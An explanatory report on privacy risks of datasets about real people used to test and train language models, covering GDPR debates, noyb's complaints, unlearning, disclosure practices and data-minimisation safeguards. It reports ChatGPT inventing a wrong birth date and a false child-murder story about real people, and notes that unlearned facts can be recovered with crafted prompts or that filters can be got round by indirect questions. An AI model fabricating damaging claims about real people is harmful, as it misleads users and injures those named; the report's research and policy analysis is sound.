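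The test's results depended heavily on how famous the person was. For the least famous tenth, it did no better than guessing, as one would expect if the models had not learned those faces. This is reassuring for obscure people, but all four models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may have learned more faces.

The test is less reliable for some groups. When human judges compared portraits of 100 celebrities with SDXL-Base's pictures, their ratings matched the software's less closely for women than for men, and for Black and Asian people than for white people. The researchers also warn against relying on the test alone for any one person. An actor could use the test as a reason to ask a company more questions, but a negative result would not prove that the model cannot draw her.

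### Do models contain personal data?

European authorities disagree about whether AI models contain personal data. If a model does, people can in principle demand that its developer correct or delete their data inside the model.

Hamburg's data-protection authority published a discussion paper in July 2024 that distinguishes a language model from the system built around it, as IAPP's *Ghosts in the algorithm* explains. In the ChatGPT system, for example, the language model is one of several components. In the authority's view, the model stores no personal data, only statistical relationships between tokens (words or parts of words). The Danish authority took a similar position. On this view, people can make requests about what goes into the system and what comes out, but not about the model itself.

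In December 2024 the EDPB took a stricter line in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish authority had requested. The EDPB wrote that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". A model counts as anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain it through queries, is insignificant. The developer has to show this for each model.

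The evidence fits the EDPB's position better. If a model consistently ranks someone's real birthplace above 100 others, it has retained the fact in a usable form, even though no single number in it stands for the town.

Hamburg's approach has a practical advantage because harm usually comes from a system's outputs, which a company can filter without changing the model. It works less well for open models such as LLaMA, which anyone can download and run. The developer does not control the outputs of downloaded copies, so a person would have to approach every organisation that uses the model.

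The disagreement also affects models trained on data the developer had no right to use. Under the Opinion, such a model may still be lawful to use if it is anonymous. If it contains personal data, the original breach may also make its later use unlawful. Neither document binds the courts.

### A wrong birth date and a false murder

The best-known attempt to correct a fact in a chatbot is a complaint about a date of birth, which noyb filed against OpenAI with the Austrian data-protection authority in April 2024 on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) reports that Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed he was the complainant.

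*ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (noyb, 2024) describes a complaint by a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong instead of indicating that it lacked the data. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying this was impossible. It could block answers to questions that mentioned his name, but then ChatGPT would give no information about him at all. When he asked for a copy of his data, OpenAI did not tell him what data it held or where the data came from. noyb asked the data protection authority to order OpenAI to comply and to fine it.

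The complaint has moved slowly. The Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement in May 2024, and in June OpenAI sent Schrems a reply that noyb considered incomplete. In September the authority decided that it could not handle the case alone, because OpenAI's main European establishment is in Ireland. The Irish authority passed the case to a complaint-handling unit on 20 January 2025. That is the last step in noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, which still listed the case as pending at the end of 2025.

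noyb filed a second complaint in March 2025, this time in Norway. ChatGPT had told a man who asked about himself that he had murdered two of his children and gone to prison. The story was invented, but it used his real name and some true details of his life. By October 2026 this case was also with the Irish authority, as reported by Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*.

Jansen suggests that an invented statement about a real person may or may not be personal data, depending on whether it appears factual or fictional. That seems a sensible way to separate the murder story from, say, a comic poem about a politician. Excluding all false statements would be strange, because the GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, and there would then be nothing to correct.

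The EDPB's draft scraping guidelines support noyb on accuracy. They state that if a developer expects a model to produce personal data, those outputs must comply with the accuracy principle too. But a correct dataset would not necessarily have helped Schrems. A chatbot can give a wrong birthday because its training data contained the wrong date, or because it had not learned the date and made one up. Correcting the data prevents only the first kind of mistake, and only in models trained afterwards.

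Blocking every answer that names a public figure, such as a minister, is a crude remedy because voters may want to ask about her record. A filter that withholds only her date of birth would be better, but users could still get round it, for instance by asking how old she was when she took office.

### What unlearning can show

The only certain way to make a model unlearn data is to retrain it from scratch without that data. Retraining is too expensive to do for every request, but a company could collect requests and leave the requesters' data out of its next model.

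Most research therefore looks for approximations that need less computation. Some methods adjust the model so that it gives the unwanted answer less often, or find and change the parts that seem to produce it. Others train a second model to copy the first one's behaviour on everything except the unwanted data. These methods require access to the model's weights. Someone without that access can only filter the model's inputs and outputs, which leaves the information in the model.

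It is much harder to show that a model has lost a person's birth date than to show that it no longer gives the date in reply to a particular set of questions. Staufer's 2025 review notes that attackers can often recover supposedly unlearned information with carefully written prompts or a little further training. Facts are also connected, so a model that has lost an actor's birth date may still state that she turned 40 on the day of a certain premiere, which reveals the date.

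WikiMem's two ways of counting show how a test can wrongly suggest that a model has forgotten a fact. Suppose a model gives a fact in all 11 phrasings before unlearning and in only one afterwards. The fact is forgotten by the all-or-nothing count but not by the lenient one, and anyone who uses the remaining phrasing will still get the answer. A company that wants to prove it has honoured a deletion request should therefore use the lenient count and include hostile prompts as well as ordinary ones.

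According to the EDPB's July 2026 draft, unlearning could become an alternative to output filters or retraining for sensitive data if an algorithm can one day guarantee deletion.

Unlearning methods also need a precise list of what to remove. The maker of an entity dataset can easily provide part of that list, by identifying every fact in a person's row. But an actor's birth date may also appear on thousands of web pages in the training data. If the developer retrains the model without her row but keeps those pages, the model will probably learn the date again.

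## What dataset creators disclose about the people in their data

People in a dataset can learn about it only from what its creators publish, unless the creators have contacted them. The creators may publish a paper with an ethics statement, a checklist, a metadata file or a website notice. Conferences and lawmakers now require some of these documents, but the required answers often omit what a person in the data would most want to know.

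### The questions authors have to answer

Dataset creators answer the most thorough questions about their data voluntarily. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document answering such questions, like the datasheet for an electronic component, which describes how the component behaves and what to use it for. They wanted creators to read the questions before collecting any data, while the creators could still change their plans. They opposed automating the answers because the questions were meant to make creators think.

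The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs leading conferences on language technology. Authors who submit a paper through its shared reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, must fill in a checklist. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a separate track for papers on datasets and evaluation, where authors must describe their data in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that the Croissant file must now also cover matters such as limitations, biases and intended uses. NeurIPS (2026) lists the required fields in its hosting guidelines.

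| Topic | Gebru and colleagues | ACL Rolling Review | NeurIPS dataset metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | Whether anyone can identify individuals "either directly or indirectly", and how | Steps to check for anything that "names or uniquely identifies individual people", and to protect it | One field for "personal or sensitive information" |
| Notice | Whether the makers notified people, with the exact wording | No question | No field |
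| Consent | Whether people consented, how, and whether they can withdraw | "Whether and how consent was obtained" | No field |
| Legal basis | No direct question, but one on impact assessments | Authors who use data without consent should justify their legal basis | No field |

The ACL checklist comes closest to asking for a GDPR analysis, but a team building an entity dataset could easily miss the relevant parts. The advice on legal basis appears under a question about licences, and the question about consent is in the section on research with human annotators or participants. A team that only downloaded Wikidata may think that section does not apply.

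The NeurIPS field for personal information includes examples such as gender, age, health and political beliefs, but not names. Someone with a table of named actors and their awards might therefore conclude that they have nothing to declare. In its general code of ethics, NeurIPS also asks authors who create a dataset about real people to get those people's consent or explain why they could not.

Dataset creators do not always give useful answers to questions about the people in their data. The Pile is an 800-gigabyte collection of text used to train many language models. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) answers the question about identifying individuals with "Not applicable" for the collection as a whole. On consent, it says the extent "varies by dataset" and refers readers to another paper. Yet Staufer describes a later project, ProPILE, whose researchers extracted email addresses, phone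 numbers and family relations from the Pile to test what models reveal about people.

For some datasets, "not applicable" would be a reasonable answer to the questions on notice and consent. *JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025) presents about 78,000 short moral examples that paid workers wrote, such as throwing a stone into a donation box. Examples like this don't describe a particular person whom the dataset's creators could notify.

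### Who checks the answers

At ACL conferences, ordinary reviewers see the Responsible NLP checklist and treat it as one factor in their evaluation. Authors can answer "no" if they justify it. For instance, a team that needs real names to test a model's memory can explain why it did not remove them. Authors who systematically give neither a justification nor a reference to the relevant section of their paper face desk rejection, meaning rejection without a full review. Misleading answers can also lead to desk rejection, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

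Reviewers can request a separate ethics review for serious problems. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) write in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that inadequate consent or a badly completed checklist does not by itself justify a full ethics review. They want reviewers to raise such problems directly with a paper's authors, partly because unnecessary referrals had overloaded the people who handle them.

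ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* tells ethics reviewers to apply the ACL's code of ethics rather than national or regional laws, since authors may work where other laws apply. This is sensible for an international conference, but it means that an ethics reviewer would not normally object if a team in Berlin had failed to inform people under Article 14 of the GDPR. Authors can use the checklist to justify their legal basis, but nobody in the process is responsible for checking whether the justification is correct.

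Ethics reviewers can still object to the potential harm. One of the guidelines' sample reviews discusses a system that could reveal who is gay or transgender, including people who have not told anyone. The reviewer sees no remedy except a promise not to release the model, data or code. A column of spouses in an entity dataset could raise the same concern because it could also reveal people's sexual orientation.

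At NeurIPS, software checks whether the metadata file is valid and sufficiently complete, and reviewers check that it contains the required information. Omitting that information can lead to rejection. The software cannot verify whether a statement about sensitive data is true, so checking this depends on a reviewer looking at the dataset. NeurIPS tells reviewers in its 2026 guidelines that a "no" on the general paper checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper. Reviewers can refer ethical concerns to specialist reviewers and may take their comments into account.

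Since EMNLP 2025, one of its main conferences, the ACL has published authors' completed checklists as appendices to their papers. An athlete who finds herself in a dataset can therefore look up what its creators told the reviewers, although the answer may only refer her to a section of the paper.

### Four statements compared

These disclosures differ widely across four recent papers. Three use Wikidata or Wikipedia. The fourth uses LinkedIn profiles and has a much more detailed data-protection analysis than the others. "Not stated" means the paper does not give the information, though the team may have addressed it elsewhere.

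| | WikiMem (Staufer) | RedirectQA (Nishida and colleagues) | *NAMESAKES* | 939 professionals (Żatuchin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Wikidata | Wikidata and Wikipedia | English Wikipedia | Public LinkedIn search results |
| Living people | Not stated | "Some entities may correspond to public figures" | All are "public figures"; living and dead not separated | All 939 are living and identifiable |
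| Sensitive facts | Not stated | No "private or newly collected" sensitive information | Race and gender labels, for internal use only | None in the list |
| Legal basis | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Legitimate interest |
| Notice to the people | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Public notice on a website |
| Removal route | Not stated | Not stated | Opt-out on request | Removal on request, by email |

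WikiMem, the test of what language models have memorised, has the shortest statement. Staufer writes that "no personal data was introduced beyond existing Wikidata entries". The statement gives the source of the facts but not Staufer's legal basis for copying them.

The statement also gives little idea of how many people are in the dataset. Besides the 200 people tested, WikiMem lists 100 randomly chosen people for each of its 243 properties, along with their values, to supply wrong answers, which adds about 24,300 facts. Some of the people listed under the property "convicted of" are dead, but any who are living may now have their conviction in a second public file. A sentence on how Staufer handled that property would have been more useful than the general assurance.

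Nishida and colleagues made RedirectQA to test whether models recognise the same person under different names. In their statement, they address copyright by giving the licence for each source. On people, they say only that some entries "may" describe public figures, although the paper's examples include Stevie Wonder and Cristiano Ronaldo. An entry needed only one view of its Wikipedia page in 2024 to pass the popularity filter.

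The paper should also have commented on the alternative names, which include pseudonyms and birth names. These are harmless for Stevie Wonder, but a transgender person's former name, for example, can reveal their transition to someone who knew only their current name. The GDPR probably does not apply to these researchers, who work in Japan, so the lack of a legal basis under it is not a breach. But people in the dataset might want to know how to have a former name removed.

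*NAMESAKES*, a dataset of portraits for testing image generators, acknowledges that the people in it "did not explicitly consent". The researchers defend including them on four grounds: everyone meets Wikipedia's notability criteria, the photographs carry licences that permit reuse, the purpose is to protect privacy, and a datasheet restricts how others may use the data. They promise to honour removal requests, and they record each image's source so that people can trace it.

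This answer is much better, but the argument from notability is weak for the least famous people. The researchers wanted people with a wide range of fame and accepted those whose articles had as few as ten page views. The opt-out also helps only those who find the dataset, and the paper does not mention contacting anyone.

The researchers also used Google's Gemini to label each person's race and gender from information online. They published only the totals, which showed that 938 of the 1,269 people were white. Measuring this imbalance is useful, and withholding the individual labels reduces the risk. For a team covered by the GDPR, however, labelling a named person's race would be processing special category data even if nobody outside the team saw the label.

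### The study of 939 professionals

In July 2026, Żatuchin tested whether AI models recommend particular people when asked for an estate agent, car salesperson or insurance broker (*Who Gets Named*, 2026). Four models with web search answered 120 questions five times each, and about a quarter of the 2,400 answers named an individual. Żatuchin also compared the answers with a list, compiled from LinkedIn, of 939 professionals in Poland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Lithuania and Estonia.

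The paper distinguishes having no human participants from using no personal data, two claims that authors often confuse. The study had no participants because nobody took part in an experiment, but it did use personal data because the list named living people. Research ethics committees mainly deal with participants, so a team can truthfully report that it needed no ethics approval and still have duties under the GDPR.

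Żatuchin relies on legitimate interest and summarises the reasoning:

- **Purpose:** Nobody had measured how often models name individual professionals, which affects how clients find them.
- **Necessity:** Invented or coded names could not show whether models name real people.
- **Balance:** The people or their employers had published the information so that clients would find it, and the study made no decisions about anyone. On the other hand, the people did not know about the study and could not object beforehand.

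The study's results weaken the argument that the list was necessary. Żatuchin's main measurement used software that detects names in the answers without consulting the list. The list matched only 26 people, and the paper concludes that such lists give a misleading picture of what models do. The list still helped to check the software and show the problem with lists, but a later team measuring only how often models name someone could do without one.

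Żatuchin identifies notice as the weakest part of the paper's case. He relies on Article 14's exception for disproportionate effort but calls this "contestable", because 939 people is a small group and the data were only days old. The study held no contact details, and collecting them would have meant gathering more personal data, which supports using the exception. Żatuchin published a notice on a website instead of contacting people individually.

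The argument about contact details is reasonable but not decisive, because the list linked to each person's LinkedIn profile, and LinkedIn has a messaging service. Even if writing to all 939 people was too much work, writing to the 26 whom a model had named would have taken only a few hours, and they had the most reason to want to know.

The other safeguards are unusually specific. The list holds only each person's name, professional headline, location and profile link. One named custodian keeps it in a private file and must delete it by 31 July 2028 unless a new assessment justifies keeping it. If people object, Rankfor.AI, the company running the study, removes them from the list and from stored answers, then corrects the published totals. Rankfor.AI sells services for measuring how visible businesses and people are to AI, a commercial interest that Żatuchin discloses. The company's own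 data protection officer approved the assessment, so no outsider has confirmed that it strikes the right balance. But readers can see the reasoning and disagree with it, which they cannot do with the other three papers.

### How common these statements are

Four papers cannot show what most dataset makers do, and no survey seems to count how often papers on entity datasets state a legal basis, give notice or offer removal. Broader research on dataset documentation suggests that practice is uneven. In 2024, Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou analysed 7,433 dataset cards, the description pages on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with text in every suggested section, compared with about 8% of those with no downloads. The section on social impact, bias and limitations had especially little text.

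A completed section can still be uninformative, as the Pile's datasheet shows, so researchers would have to read the answers for a survey to be useful. The ACL's decision to publish its checklists makes this easier. For every EMNLP paper that uses Wikidata entries about people, researchers could record whether the authors treated those people as identifiable and how they justified using the entries without consent.

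### What the law requires developers to publish

Two laws require public descriptions of training data, but they apply to companies that develop AI models or systems, not to someone who only compiles a dataset. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open models, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

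The European Commission's template for summaries of training data groups the data by source, such as public datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. Providers name the largest public datasets and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. Providers also state whether they trained on data from their users.

The template has no separate fields for the number of people in scraped data, the sensitive facts included about them or the provider's legal basis. A footballer might learn from a summary that a developer trained on Wikidata and reasonably guess that his entry was included. He would still have to make a GDPR request to find out what the developer holds about him.

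Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a summary of their training datasets online. The law applies to systems released since 2022. The summary must state whether the datasets contain personal information, and must also give the sources or owners of the data, the types of data, and the collection period. The law's definition of training includes testing and fine-tuning, so it can also cover a celebrity test set that a developer uses on its own model.

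AB 2013 uses the CCPA's definition of personal information, which excludes publicly available facts. A developer whose only data about people were actors' birth dates and awards from newspapers could truthfully state that its datasets contain no personal information, though under the GDPR it would hold personal data on every one of those actors. Few large developers could make that statement, because they train on so much else. Even when a developer discloses that its datasets contain personal information, an actor could not learn from that answer whether she is in the data or how to be removed.

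Developers' published documents vary in detail. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries under California law that describe broad categories of data, such as public web pages, licensed material and user data, but do not list every dataset. Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions released in September 2025, came with a summary under the EU AI Act. Its developers also provide a contact for people who want their personal data removed, which is more useful to an individual than a list of sources.

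The main dispute has been about trade secrets. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to reveal valuable information about its datasets and violate its right to free speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Trade secrecy matters less for small test sets, because their makers usually want others to know exactly what is in them.

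### A specimen disclosure

The example below is for an imaginary company in Dublin that tests its language model on facts about 1,000 living people. It could appear both in a paper and on the company's website. A state university would usually cite its public task as the legal basis instead of legitimate interest, and name the law that gives it that task. A team not subject to the GDPR could leave out the legal basis but keep the rest. Whoever adapts the text should include only steps they have taken.

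> This test set gives the name, Wikidata Q-identifier, occupation, year of birth, citizenship, place of education and awards of 1,000 living actors, athletes and musicians. These facts are public, but they are also personal data under the GDPR. The controller, Example Software Ltd, Dublin, downloaded them from Wikidata on 1 September 2026 and kept only statements with a reference. It chose people with long public careers and left out family members, health, religion, sexual orientation and criminal convictions. An award or occupation may occasionally reveal a sensitive fact, and the company deletes any such entry it finds unless the person has clearly made the fact public. The company uses the data to measure its model's mistakes about real people, and does not train on the data. Its legal basis is its legitimate interest in finding and correcting these mistakes, and its website summarises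 the balancing test. By 25 September 2026, the company had written to the 820 people whose contact details it could easily find. For everyone else, its website has a searchable list of the people included. Anyone on the list can ask for a copy of their data, correct it or have it removed without giving a reason. The company's privacy officer, whose contact details are on the website, will reply within a month. People can also complain to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The company shares the file only with named research partners, who must apply every correction and removal, and will delete it by 31 December 2028.

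## Which safeguards reduce the risk to people in the data

A dataset maker can reduce the risk to people at every stage, from deciding whom to include to answering removal requests years later. Early decisions usually protect people best, because nobody can leak or misuse a fact the maker never collected.

### Invented people

The safest training data describes no real people. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning on 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each author, on topics such as their birthplace, parents and books. The researchers trained a model on all 200 authors and then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them.

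Because the authors were invented, the researchers could also train a second model without the unwanted authors and compare the two. This is impractical for a real person whose data are scattered through a model's original training text. None of the methods they tried made the first model behave as if it had never seen the unwanted authors.

When GPT-4 invented 50 authors in a trial, it gave most of them birth years between 1970 and 1980 and filled their book titles with words like "shadows" and "tides". A model could guess such facts without having learned them, so the researchers specified details such as birthplace, birth year and genre themselves.

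Invented people also let researchers study sensitive facts without putting any real person's details in a dataset. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, made 40 profiles with seven attributes each, including religion, and turned them into 1,400 question-and-answer pairs in five languages. When they used only English data to make the model Qwen2 forget some profiles, it began answering in Chinese, whatever the language of the question. A score based on matching the expected words counted the facts as forgotten, even if the Chinese answers still contained them.

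An invented name may still belong to a real person. For *Let My Data Go* (2026), a study of whether data brokers honour deletion requests, researchers checked that their two made-up identities matched no one, living or dead. Checking 200 names is harder. If a team releases a model trained on data that gives someone with a common name an invented religion, the model could attribute that religion to a real person with the same name. The profiles in *μ²-Bench* (2026) are mostly harmless details, such as a favourite fruit or a childhood toy, so a match with a real person would matter less.

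The main drawback of invented profiles is their lack of realism. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the "de facto testbed" for unlearning, and *FAME* (2025) extends the idea to five languages, with tests for forgetting either a whole person or selected facts. But *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) points out that facts added through later training are relatively isolated, while facts from a model's original training may be entangled with much of its other knowledge. A method that removes a fictitious author may therefore fail on a real one. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), which also uses invented profiles, acknowledges that they lack the noise and ambiguity of real personal data.

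### When a test needs real people

Researchers cannot use invented people to test what a model has already learned about real ones. Staufer needed real names to find out which facts about them models had memorised, and Żatuchin needed them to check whether chatbots recommend particular estate agents. Even Maini and colleagues included questions about real authors, to see whether unlearning had damaged the model's other knowledge.

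The case for real names is weaker in *StaleBench* (2026), which tests whether an AI agent's memory retrieves the current version of a fact or an outdated one. It uses Wikidata facts about real people, including their political parties. According to its ethics statement, replacing the names would remove the problem under study. But if the test supplies both the old fact and the new one, using the same made-up name for a person throughout would seem to preserve the change. Real names would be necessary only if the result depends on what the software had already learned about these people.

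A test of facts that do not change can use data about dead people, whom the GDPR does not protect. If the dataset includes their family members, it should be limited to people who died long ago, because even someone who died in 1950 may have a living child aged 76.

### Choosing people and properties

A notability threshold keeps many people with no public role out of the dataset. For instance, the dataset's maker could require a minimum number of page views in each of the past 24 months, so that one month in the news is not enough to qualify.

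But a threshold limits what the research can show. In Staufer's results, LLaMA 3.1-8B's memorisation rate for lesser-known people was 58% of its rate for well-known people. For Mistral-Small-24B, the figure was 36%. Because the ratio differs between models, a researcher who tests only famous people cannot use a standard ratio to estimate the rate for everyone else. Lesser-known people may also be harmed most if a model reveals something about them.

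The maker can leave out minors by excluding anyone under 18 on the release date, and anyone without a birth date unless other facts show that they are an adult. This rules out research on child actors and young athletes. Dropping the properties for spouses, parents and children removes relatives' names from other people's rows. Most relatives should fail the notability threshold, but some will still have rows of their own.

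A list of properties to keep is safer than a list of properties to remove, because it excludes by default any sensitive property that Wikidata adds later. Leaving properties out often has little effect on the research. Staufer's reported results use five of WikiMem's 243 properties, so leaving out "blood type" and "convicted of" would not have changed them. The scoring formula also does not need the names attached to WikiMem's wrong answers, and omitting those names would have removed thousands of links between a person and a fact. Some sensitive facts will remain whichever properties are kept, because ordinary properties can reveal them indirectly.

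Personal data is harder to remove from free text than from structured columns. For *CatchBench* (2026), a dataset on failures of AI agents, researchers replaced people's written task descriptions with sorted keywords in 1,187 rows. They then searched for seven patterns, including email addresses and phone numbers, and found none. They warn that this is "not a guarantee that no indirect identifier survives". A pattern search would miss a phrase such as "the only female judge in the county", which identifies someone without naming her.

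### Publishing identifiers instead of values

A dataset maker can publish a list of Q-identifiers and property codes with a script that fetches the values from Wikidata. A row might contain only Q42 and P569, and the script would look up Douglas Adams's date of birth when someone runs the test. If Wikidata's volunteers correct a date or delete a private address, the next person to run the script gets the corrected entry.

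The drawback is that the answers change over time, so two teams that run the script in March and September may score their models against different facts. The script could request each entry as it stood on a fixed date, since Wikidata normally keeps old versions, but that would also bring back errors that volunteers have since corrected. A reasonable compromise is to fetch current values, record the date, and report how many answers have changed since the first release.

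*Presentation, Not Mechanism* (2026) takes a similar approach with discussions on the software site GitHub and past versions of Wikipedia articles, publishing event codes, labels and source addresses without the original text. The paper describes this release as "retraceable rather than fully anonymized". A list of Q-identifiers is also retraceable, since anyone can look them up. The list itself can be sensitive if its maker chose people for a sensitive reason. For example, a file of 500 Q-identifiers titled "politicians with convictions" reveals that these people have convictions, even if it contains no values.

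### Hashed usernames in Wiki-Talkie

Replacing names with codes gives little protection when the data also include searchable text. To test how well AI agents imitate human discussion, Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues (2026), in *Wiki-Talkie*, collected about 91,000 discussions from Wikipedia's talk pages, where volunteers debate changes to articles. Most of the roughly 20,000 editors are not public figures, but anyone who publishes text about public figures faces the same problem.

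The researchers replaced each username with a code produced by a hash function, which always gives the same code for the same text. Wikipedia usernames are public, so an attacker could run all of them through an ordinary hash function and look for matches. To prevent this, the researchers added a secret string, called a salt, to each username before hashing it. Only the principal investigator has access to the salt.

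The salt protects the usernames, but the dataset contains the editors' comments, which are still on Wikipedia with signatures. Fucci and colleagues acknowledge that someone could search for a distinctive phrase and find out who wrote it. The dataset also gives the titles of the article and the discussion, which makes the original comment even easier to find. Real names may remain where editors mentioned them in the discussion.

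Fucci and colleagues write that the dataset exposes nothing that was not already public, although organising the comments may make them easier to search. This is true of the comments, but the dataset also includes a language model's classification of the editors on eight traits, such as whether their tone is conciliatory or confrontational. Anyone who traces a comment to its author can attach these labels to a real person, who never published them.

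The dataset also includes a short profile of each editor. A language model wrote these from the editors' user pages, with instructions to leave out names and contact details. One of the researchers checked 50 profiles and found two leaks, a middle name and a username. At that rate, about 800 of the 20,000 profiles would contain a leak, but because the sample was so small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 2,700. Some profiles printed in the paper also keep exact registration dates or unusual combinations of job and place.

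The results suggest that a later release could omit the profiles. When models had to write an editor's next comment, seeing the editor's past comments made their text more similar to the real comment, but seeing the profile generally made it less similar. Fucci and colleagues call the weak effect of personal details encouraging for privacy. They consider the remaining risk proportionate to the value of studying online discussion at scale.

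### Access and licences

Restricting access reduces the number of people who could misuse a dataset. Anyone who wants the Wiki-Talkie dataset has to say who they are and how they plan to use it, which discourages bulk copying and gives the researchers a list of users to contact. The requirement also causes some delay for honest applicants and extra work for whoever handles the requests.

Wiki-Talkie's licence undermines this control because it lets recipients share copies with anyone. The dataset carries a Creative Commons licence because its comments come from Wikipedia. Fucci and colleagues ask recipients not to identify or impersonate editors, but describe this as a research norm, not a binding condition.

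Limits on use work better alongside technical measures. *APeB* (2026), which presents a dataset of online shopping records, states that the data is not for identifying individuals or joining with outside sources. It also describes plans to check each record for account identifiers and precise times before release, and to cap how much of each shopper's history is included. These measures would leave less identifying information for someone who ignores the terms.

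A licence on a public file of Wikidata entities may be hard to enforce because the facts are in the public domain. A contract that recipients sign before downloading is stronger, but it binds only those who sign. Żatuchin avoids relying on either by keeping the list of names private and publishing the results under codes. Other researchers can check the calculations but cannot repeat the test on the same people without access to the list.

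### Removals and new versions

After release, people in the data need an address to write to and someone who will answer. A team can make removals quick by planning for them. Żatuchin's list links each person to one public profile, so removing someone means deleting one line. A removal may also require changes to other files. The StaleBench release includes 30,818 stored model outputs, and deleting a politician from the list of facts would not delete any outputs that mention her.

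Refreshing a dataset from Wikidata corrects old errors, but it can also bring back someone who asked to be removed, so the maker needs a blocklist like the one Wiki-Talkie has. Publishing the blocked Q-identifiers would draw attention to the people who objected. The maker should therefore keep the list private and announce only how many people each new version leaves out.

Version numbers let a dataset's maker remove people while researchers can still compare models fairly. If version 1.1 has 12 fewer people than version 1.0, researchers can recalculate older models' scores without those 12. The maker should also take version 1.0 off the download page. Existing copies will still circulate, as they did with MS-Celeb-1M, and Fucci and colleagues can only ask recipients to use the latest release.

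StaleBench, by contrast, covers 2010 to 2020, and its makers will not update it. This spares people from continued tracking, but if it records a politician's party wrongly, no later version will correct the error.

### Matching the measures to the draft guidelines

The EDPB's draft scraping guidelines list measures for data minimisation, meaning collecting and keeping no more personal data than the purpose requires. The draft has web pages in mind, but most of the measures have an equivalent for entity datasets:

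| Measure in the draft | Equivalent for an entity dataset |
|---|---|
| Consider synthetic data | Use invented people if they can answer the question |
| Define precise collection criteria | Set a notability threshold and list the properties to keep |
| Map and inventory the data | Record whom each property describes and what it could reveal |
| Filter out unnecessary categories | Drop health, family and other properties the test does not need |
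| Exclude sites that structurally contain data on minors or other sensitive data | Exclude people under 18 |
| Exclude sites that oppose scraping | Check this for added text or photographs, since Wikidata offers its data for download |
| Filter out data with a recognisable format | Search free text for phone numbers and email addresses |
| Replace real data with synthetic data where feasible | Use invented people for trial runs and examples |
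| Anonymise or pseudonymise where feasible | Publish totals, or results under random codes |

Access limits and removal contacts are not on this list, because they do not reduce how much data the maker collects. The EDPB deals with opt-out lists separately, under the balancing test. An identifier-only release reduces what the maker publishes, but any values stored on the maker's own computers still count as personal data.

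### A test set of 5,000 people before and after

Suppose a company plans to test its language model on Wikidata entries for 5,000 living people, with 24 properties for each person. The numbers below are illustrative and assume that every entry is complete.

| Step | Living people | Properties | Facts held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 5,000 | 24 | 120,000 |
| Use invented people to check the scoring software | 4,200 | 24 | 100,800 |
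| Use people who died before 1926 for facts that do not change | 3,000 | 24 | 72,000 |
| Require sustained public attention | 1,900 | 24 | 45,600 |
| Leave out minors and people listed only as relatives | 1,800 | 24 | 43,200 |
| Drop family, sensitive and unnecessary properties | 1,800 | 6 | 10,800 |
| Publish Q-identifiers and a script, without values | 1,800 | 6 | 10,800 |
| Remove people who object in the first year | 1,785 | 6 | 10,710 |

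The six remaining properties are occupation, employer, sports team, citizenship, awards and best-known work. All of them can change, so the company needs living people to test them. Dropping the other 18 properties removed three quarters of the facts left at that stage without reducing the number of people, so the results for these six are just as precise. The company now holds 91% fewer facts about living people than it planned to.

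Reducing the number of people from 5,000 to 1,800 makes the estimates less precise. If the model gets 40% of the answers about one property wrong, the margin of error rises from about 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points. But notifying everyone becomes more practical. At ten minutes each, writing to 1,800 people takes 300 hours, compared with more than 800 hours for 5,000.

The larger loss is that the test no longer covers lesser-known people. If the company needs to know how its model treats them, it could add a separate sample of 200 of them, write to each person first, keep their names private and publish only the totals. Contacting them would take about 33 hours.
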